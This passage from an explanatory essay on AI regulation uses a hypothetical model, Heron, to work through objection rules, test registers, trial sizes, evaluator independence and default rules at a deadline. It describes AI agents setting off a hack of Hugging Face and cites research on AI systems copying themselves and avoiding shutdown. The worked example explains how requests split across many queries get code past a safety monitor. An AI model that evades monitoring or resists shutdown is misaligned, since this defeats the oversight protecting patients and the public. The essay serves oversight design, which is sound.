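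For Heron, the regulator could have specialists measure how often split requests get through, and have a jury set the limit after hearing from the hospital, the programmers and Larkfield. The jury should set the limit before anyone knows the result, so that neither side can ask for a stricter or looser one once it sees which would help.

### Objections that someone can answer

Objections that nobody can fully answer help a party that wants to delay a decision. The regulator could accept an objection only if it gives a reason to doubt a particular step in the safety case and names the evidence that would answer it. The regulator would reject "Heron has not been proved safe" but accept "The monitoring reads one request at a time, so it will miss an attack spread over twelve requests. I will withdraw this objection if the monitoring catches such attacks in a test." An independent chair would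 close the objection once that evidence arrived, and only new evidence could reopen it.

The six people who reviewed DeepMind's safety case worked much like this, and they produced a list of questions that DeepMind could answer one by one. They had a clear argument to review, which is unusual. Cotra (2026) complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control, so an honest critic may have to say that no existing test would satisfy them. The chair should record such an objection as unanswerable for now and leave it open until the deadline, because dismissing it would penalise the critic for a gap in the science.

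The rule also favours people who can afford experts. The Cumbrian farmers would have met it easily, since they said exactly how fencing in the sheep would ruin the experiment, but a patient who fears a break-in may need a clerk to help turn that fear into a question about a particular ward or machine.

People can discuss what would change their minds without changing them much. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spend eight weeks reading each other's arguments and looking for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their views. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on shorter-term predictions. The institute published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100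 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

The exercise showed what they disagreed about. One of the best cruxes was whether, before 2030, evaluators such as METR would find that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Even answering that question would have closed only a small part of the gap. When the institute asked about a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were much closer, at 40% and 30%. A large part of the dispute was therefore about how soon things might go wrong, which no forum with a February deadline could have resolved.

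AI has since progressed faster than the sceptics expected. In an earlier tournament by the same institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. Systems from two companies did so in July 2025. In 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models set off a hack that compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That is closer to the crux than anything the participants had seen in 2023, though it is not the finding they described. Neither event shows which group was right about catastrophe.

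People who can't agree on a forecast can sometimes agree on what to do. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. The same month, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. That November, people from both sides published a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk* listing what they agreed on. They still disagreed about how soon AI might match people at everything. But they agreed that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims people give them, that such systems shouldn't control critical infrastructure, and that transparency and auditing are worth having. For a regulator, the agreement on transparency and auditing is more useful than a compromise on dates. But both sides wanted to be understood, and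 neither was selling a product that the other's view would have kept off the market.

### A register of tests

Larkfield could mislead the regulator with true results because nobody knew how many results were missing. A register would solve most of this. Everyone who plans to test Heron would list the test in advance, with its method and number of trials, and post the result whatever it was.

Medicine provides good evidence for registering studies in advance. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the US Food and Drug Administration's records of 74 antidepressant trials with what journals had published. The agency had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were not published and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. In the journals, 94% of the published trials appeared to have succeeded, while the agency had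 judged only 51% of all the trials positive. Turner's team could discover this only because companies had to register their trials with the agency first.

In AI, a register would also have to record how testers set up the model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra model scored 63% on one benchmark with the standard harness (a set of tools a model can use) and 99.9% when the Arc Prize Foundation, which created the benchmark, gave it a particularly powerful one. Both scores are correct, and OpenAI is open about publishing figures from the best possible conditions. But a company that registered its harness beforehand couldn't choose which score to publish after seeing both.

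AI researchers rarely work this way. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) scored eight influential papers on each practice from 0 (absent) to 2 (standard fully met). The two papers on red-teaming and safety evaluation both got 0 for reporting their results in full, and independent verification scored near 0 in every group. Eight papers is a tiny sample, and their authors had never seen the scoring scheme.

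Researchers agree on good practice more than they follow it. In a 2026 consensus study, experts endorsed 27 of 32 proposed practices for evaluating AI. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes one way to prepare for such a study. Its researchers reviewed the literature on evaluation, then used the results in a Delphi exercise, in which experts usually rate proposals over several rounds and see how others have answered. They warn that their review relied heavily on highly cited work and may have missed marginal views. Expert endorsement also doesn't show that a practice catches dangerous models. Still, a regulator could adopt a list of endorsed practices before any dispute begins, when nobody knows whose product it will hurt.

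A public register shows rivals what a company is working on, and a developer could train its model to pass a test it had read about. The regulator can reduce both problems by keeping entries sealed until the tests are finished. Researchers also need room to explore, as Sören Mindermann said of scheming research, and they would explore less if they had to register every idea. They could run unregistered tests as long as they labelled them as exploratory and nobody treated the results as confirmation.

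### How many trials are enough

A very small test can easily produce a reassuring result by luck, so the regulator should also set a minimum size based on the jury's limit. Suppose the jury allows at most 2% of split attacks to both produce working code and escape the monitoring. As with Imran's threshold, showing that the limit is met takes 150 attacks without an escape.

The minimum should apply only to claims that something is safe or that a rate is low, because a single attack that others can reproduce is enough to show a flaw. The attacks also need to differ, since sending the same twelve requests 150 times would reveal little more than sending them once.

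Making a test larger doesn't by itself stop a company from reporting only its best result. If Heron's true rate were exactly 2%, a test of 150 attacks would come out clean about 5% of the time. A company that quietly ran the test ten times would have a 39% chance of getting at least one clean result to show the regulator, so it should have to register every run.

Larkfield's two outside testers made 40 attempts in ten days. At that pace, 150 would take them 38 days, and the 1,500 Ruth wants would take more than a year. Requiring a high minimum number of attempts can therefore be a delaying tactic, especially if someone proposes raising it after a test has begun. Software can run many attacks much faster than people, but it may miss the kinds of attack people would invent.

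### Who pays, and who shouldn't decide

Readers need to know about a tester's interests when they can't check the tester's work. Everyone who submits evidence should disclose who paid for it, who supplied access to the model, what they stand to gain, and any relevant personal ties. METR already discloses personal ties and its free use of companies' models. According to About METR, the organization also refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct.

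Disclosure leaves readers to decide how much the ties matter. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges argues that Anthropic can take back whatever authority it gives METR, which is hard to answer. Gyges also argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. But METR's November review contradicted what Anthropic told the public in August, so METR's ties evidently don't stop it from disagreeing with the company. A rule as strict as the one for accountants might also leave few qualified people to do the work.

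Evaluators that don't take developers' money usually need another funder. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that it was unclear who would pay them. METR, the best-known evaluator, raised commitments of about $71 million from donors in six months, according to its *Updates*. A smaller group that tests chatbots in Swahili can't count on that kind of support. A government could charge every developer a fee and let an independent body choose the evaluators, so that Larkfield would pay for the scrutiny without hiring the evaluators itself.

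Tobacco control goes beyond disclosure. Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, adopted in 2003, obliges governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. Guidelines from 2008 describe the conflict between the industry and public health as irreconcilable. They advise officials to meet companies only when regulation strictly requires it, to hold those meetings in public, and to reject voluntary agreements with the industry. The rule limits the industry's influence over officials, but cigarette makers could still submit evidence to the packaging consultation, which took place after Britain had joined the convention.

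A similar rule for AI would end private workshops between developers and the people drafting their rules. It would also rule out much of the current American approach, which is largely voluntary pledges. The argument for such a rule is that a company with billions of dollars at stake will use any role it gets in the process to protect its interests, even if everyone who works there is honest.

But AI developers have evidence that nobody else has. By 2003, independent scientists had studied smokers for half a century without needing a cigarette company's permission, whereas only Larkfield can say what its monitoring recorded. AI also has large benefits, and a developer that wants customers has some interest in safety, while cigarettes kill people who use them as intended. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) draws on the history of consumer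 products and energy to recommend using industry's expertise while verifying its claims independently.

These positions are easier to combine than they look. Larkfield and its rival should both be required to hand over their logs and answer questions, and both should have the right to correct mistakes. Neither should help choose the testers, the jury, the limit or what happens at the deadline.

### Who controls the report

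If evaluators need a developer's approval to publish a report, the developer can share results selectively by approving only the reports it likes, even if it does no testing itself. The remedy is to let evaluators publish without that approval. OpenAI and Anthropic have both moved towards this, though not equally far.

In July 2025, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outsiders could publish results from tests of a model already on sale without its approval, but needed approval to publish results from tests done before release. OpenAI also had the final say over the description of outsiders' work in its own release documents. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post.

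The companies' public position changed that September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Anonymous sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* said that both companies were still privately seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Neither company quite denied this. Anthropic replied that it didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

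On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with their staff and timely publication, and that evaluators be open about redactions and limits on what they saw. The next day, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic announced new terms for METR's access. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what they cover. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits.

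Most evaluators will start with less access. Anthropic is setting up three levels, and evaluators at the lowest, including SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those at the second level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge publicly. METR, at the third, has similar publication rights and access close to an employee's. Anthropic justifies the lowest level by saying that new evaluators need time to learn how its models work and to build a relationship. That explains why it would want to comment on their drafts, but a company can point out factual errors without the power to block a report.

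Some secrecy is justified, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) points out, and evaluators can also leak information by accident. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An opinion article in the Financial Express suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise should decide what to withhold. This would cost more and take longer, but the reviewer could be better trusted than the company to withhold attack instructions without also hiding embarrassing facts.

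Evaluators with a right to publish may still be reluctant to use it. METR and Redwood Research stood by their findings from investigating the Hugging Face hack at OpenAI, but acknowledged that worries about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Earlier in 2026, METR had sent four companies a draft of its risk report on them a week ahead, as notice and explicitly not for approval. It still left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. These choices are defensible for an organisation that depends on being invited back, but evaluators would have less reason to make them if a law guaranteed their access.

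Outside evaluators also need people inside the company to talk to them. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the firings may still deter colleagues from answering evaluators' questions. Private interviews, which METR asked for, would help only if the company couldn't punish people for giving them.

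Publication should have a timetable too, because a report released after Heron's replacement is on sale would help very few people make decisions. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends detailed public reports at least every three months, with clear procedures for escalating a serious concern.

### What happens at the deadline

A closing date for comments, like the one in the British packaging consultation, doesn't require anyone to decide. A deadline for the decision itself works only if a default rule sets the outcome if the dispute is still open by then.

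Under "hold unless shown safe", Heron stays off the market until Larkfield shows that it meets the jury's limit. Under "release unless shown dangerous", Heron goes on sale unless someone shows that it doesn't meet the limit. The choice of rule matters a lot, even with a good test. Suppose testers make 150 split attacks, the limit is 2%, and each side has to prove its case with 95% confidence.

| Attacks that escape the monitoring | What the test shows | Hold unless shown safe | Release unless shown dangerous |
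|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The rate is below 2% | Release | Release |
| 1 to 6 | Neither side has proved its case | Hold | Release |
| 7 or more | The rate is above 2% | Hold | Hold |

If Heron's true rate is 1%, well within the limit, the test will still end in the middle row about 78% of the time. If the true rate is 4%, that figure is about 60%. So the default will usually decide the outcome, which gives the people who write it more power than the testers. A test ten times as large would reduce the 78% to about 8%, but it would cost more and take longer.

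The default also determines who gains from doubt. If the rule is to hold, the rival gains, because every open question keeps Heron off the market. Larkfield then has a strong reason to produce evidence and to exaggerate how conclusive it is. If the rule is to release, Larkfield gains. At $3 million a month, it can afford to pay for a lot of doubt, and the hospital has to prove the danger using logs that Larkfield holds. Switching the default therefore only changes who has the incentive to manufacture doubt.

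American drug law once let a company sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. In 1960 the agency's reviewer Frances Kelsey judged an application for thalidomide incomplete, and she kept asking for more data while the company pressed her to approve it. Anyone who judged Kelsey only by her repeated requests might have thought she was stalling. Late in 1961, doctors in other countries linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress reversed this default, so a new drug now stays off the market until the agency approves it. The drawback is that patients sometimes wait years for a medicine that works.

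The better default depends on which mistake would be worse. Ruth estimates the loss at 5,000 and Imran at 500. If the regulator thinks each is equally likely to be right, the average loss is 2,750. With a 1% chance of harm, the expected loss is 27.5, which exceeds the benefit of 10, so the regulator should hold the release. It should release only if it thinks Ruth has less than a one in nine chance of being right. Averaging works if they disagree about what a break-in would do, but it makes no sense if they disagree about how much a patient's life matters. In that case, the jury has to choose.

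There is a strong case for holding AI systems that could do severe damage, because holding puts the burden of proof on the company that has the evidence. Its main weakness is that a rival could easily exploit it. The regulator can limit this by refusing extra time to anyone who gains from delay, unless another party has withheld evidence they need. If Larkfield hasn't produced its logs by the deadline, the regulator should assume the logs don't help Larkfield.

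A hold on Heron could also allow release to vetted customers by default, so the clinic that needs it to repair its old software would have a way to get it. That would reduce the harm from being too careful and produce some evidence from real use.

### One finding from start to finish

The dispute begins with the testers' 9 successes in 40 tries. The regulator opens a hearing in January, with a deadline of 20 February. If the question is still open then, Heron will go only to vetted customers on 1 March.

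Larkfield accepts the 9 out of 40 figure, so nobody needs to test that again. The testers object that the monitoring may miss split requests, which would undermine the third claim in Larkfield's safety case. They say they will withdraw the objection if the escape rate is below the limit. A citizens' jury hears from the hospital, the clinic and some programmers, and sets the limit at 2%.

The regulator chooses four pairs of testers, who can make 150 attacks in about ten working days. They register the plan, declare that Larkfield is giving them access and that its fee to the regulator is paying them, and agree to try the same requests on three other public models. The rival then reports that the monitoring works badly in Portuguese and provides an example that the testers can reproduce, so they write 30 of the 150 attacks in Portuguese and amend the registered plan before they start. Next,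 the rival asks for a year-long study of AI in hospitals. It doesn't say which step of the safety case the study might undermine, so the chair records the request and the deadline doesn't change.

Heron writes working code in 33 of the 150 attacks. The monitoring catches 31 of those and misses two, both in Portuguese. Two of the three other models write the same code about as often, so Larkfield was largely right about that. But the limit stands, because the jury had heard this argument before setting it.

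Two escapes in 150 trials is 1.3%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 4%. The testers publish these figures without needing Larkfield's approval, after a security reviewer has removed the wording of the attacks. Ruth adds that she would want 1,500 trials before a full launch. On 20 February neither side has proved its case, so Heron goes to vetted customers on 1 March.

Larkfield now loses money as long as the doubt lasts, and it knows where the problem is. It repairs the Portuguese monitoring and registers a second test of 150 new attacks. None escapes, and Heron goes on general sale in April over Ruth's recorded dissent. Under the opposite default, anyone could have bought Heron on 1 March with the gap still in its monitoring, and the hospital would have needed five more escapes to stop the sale.
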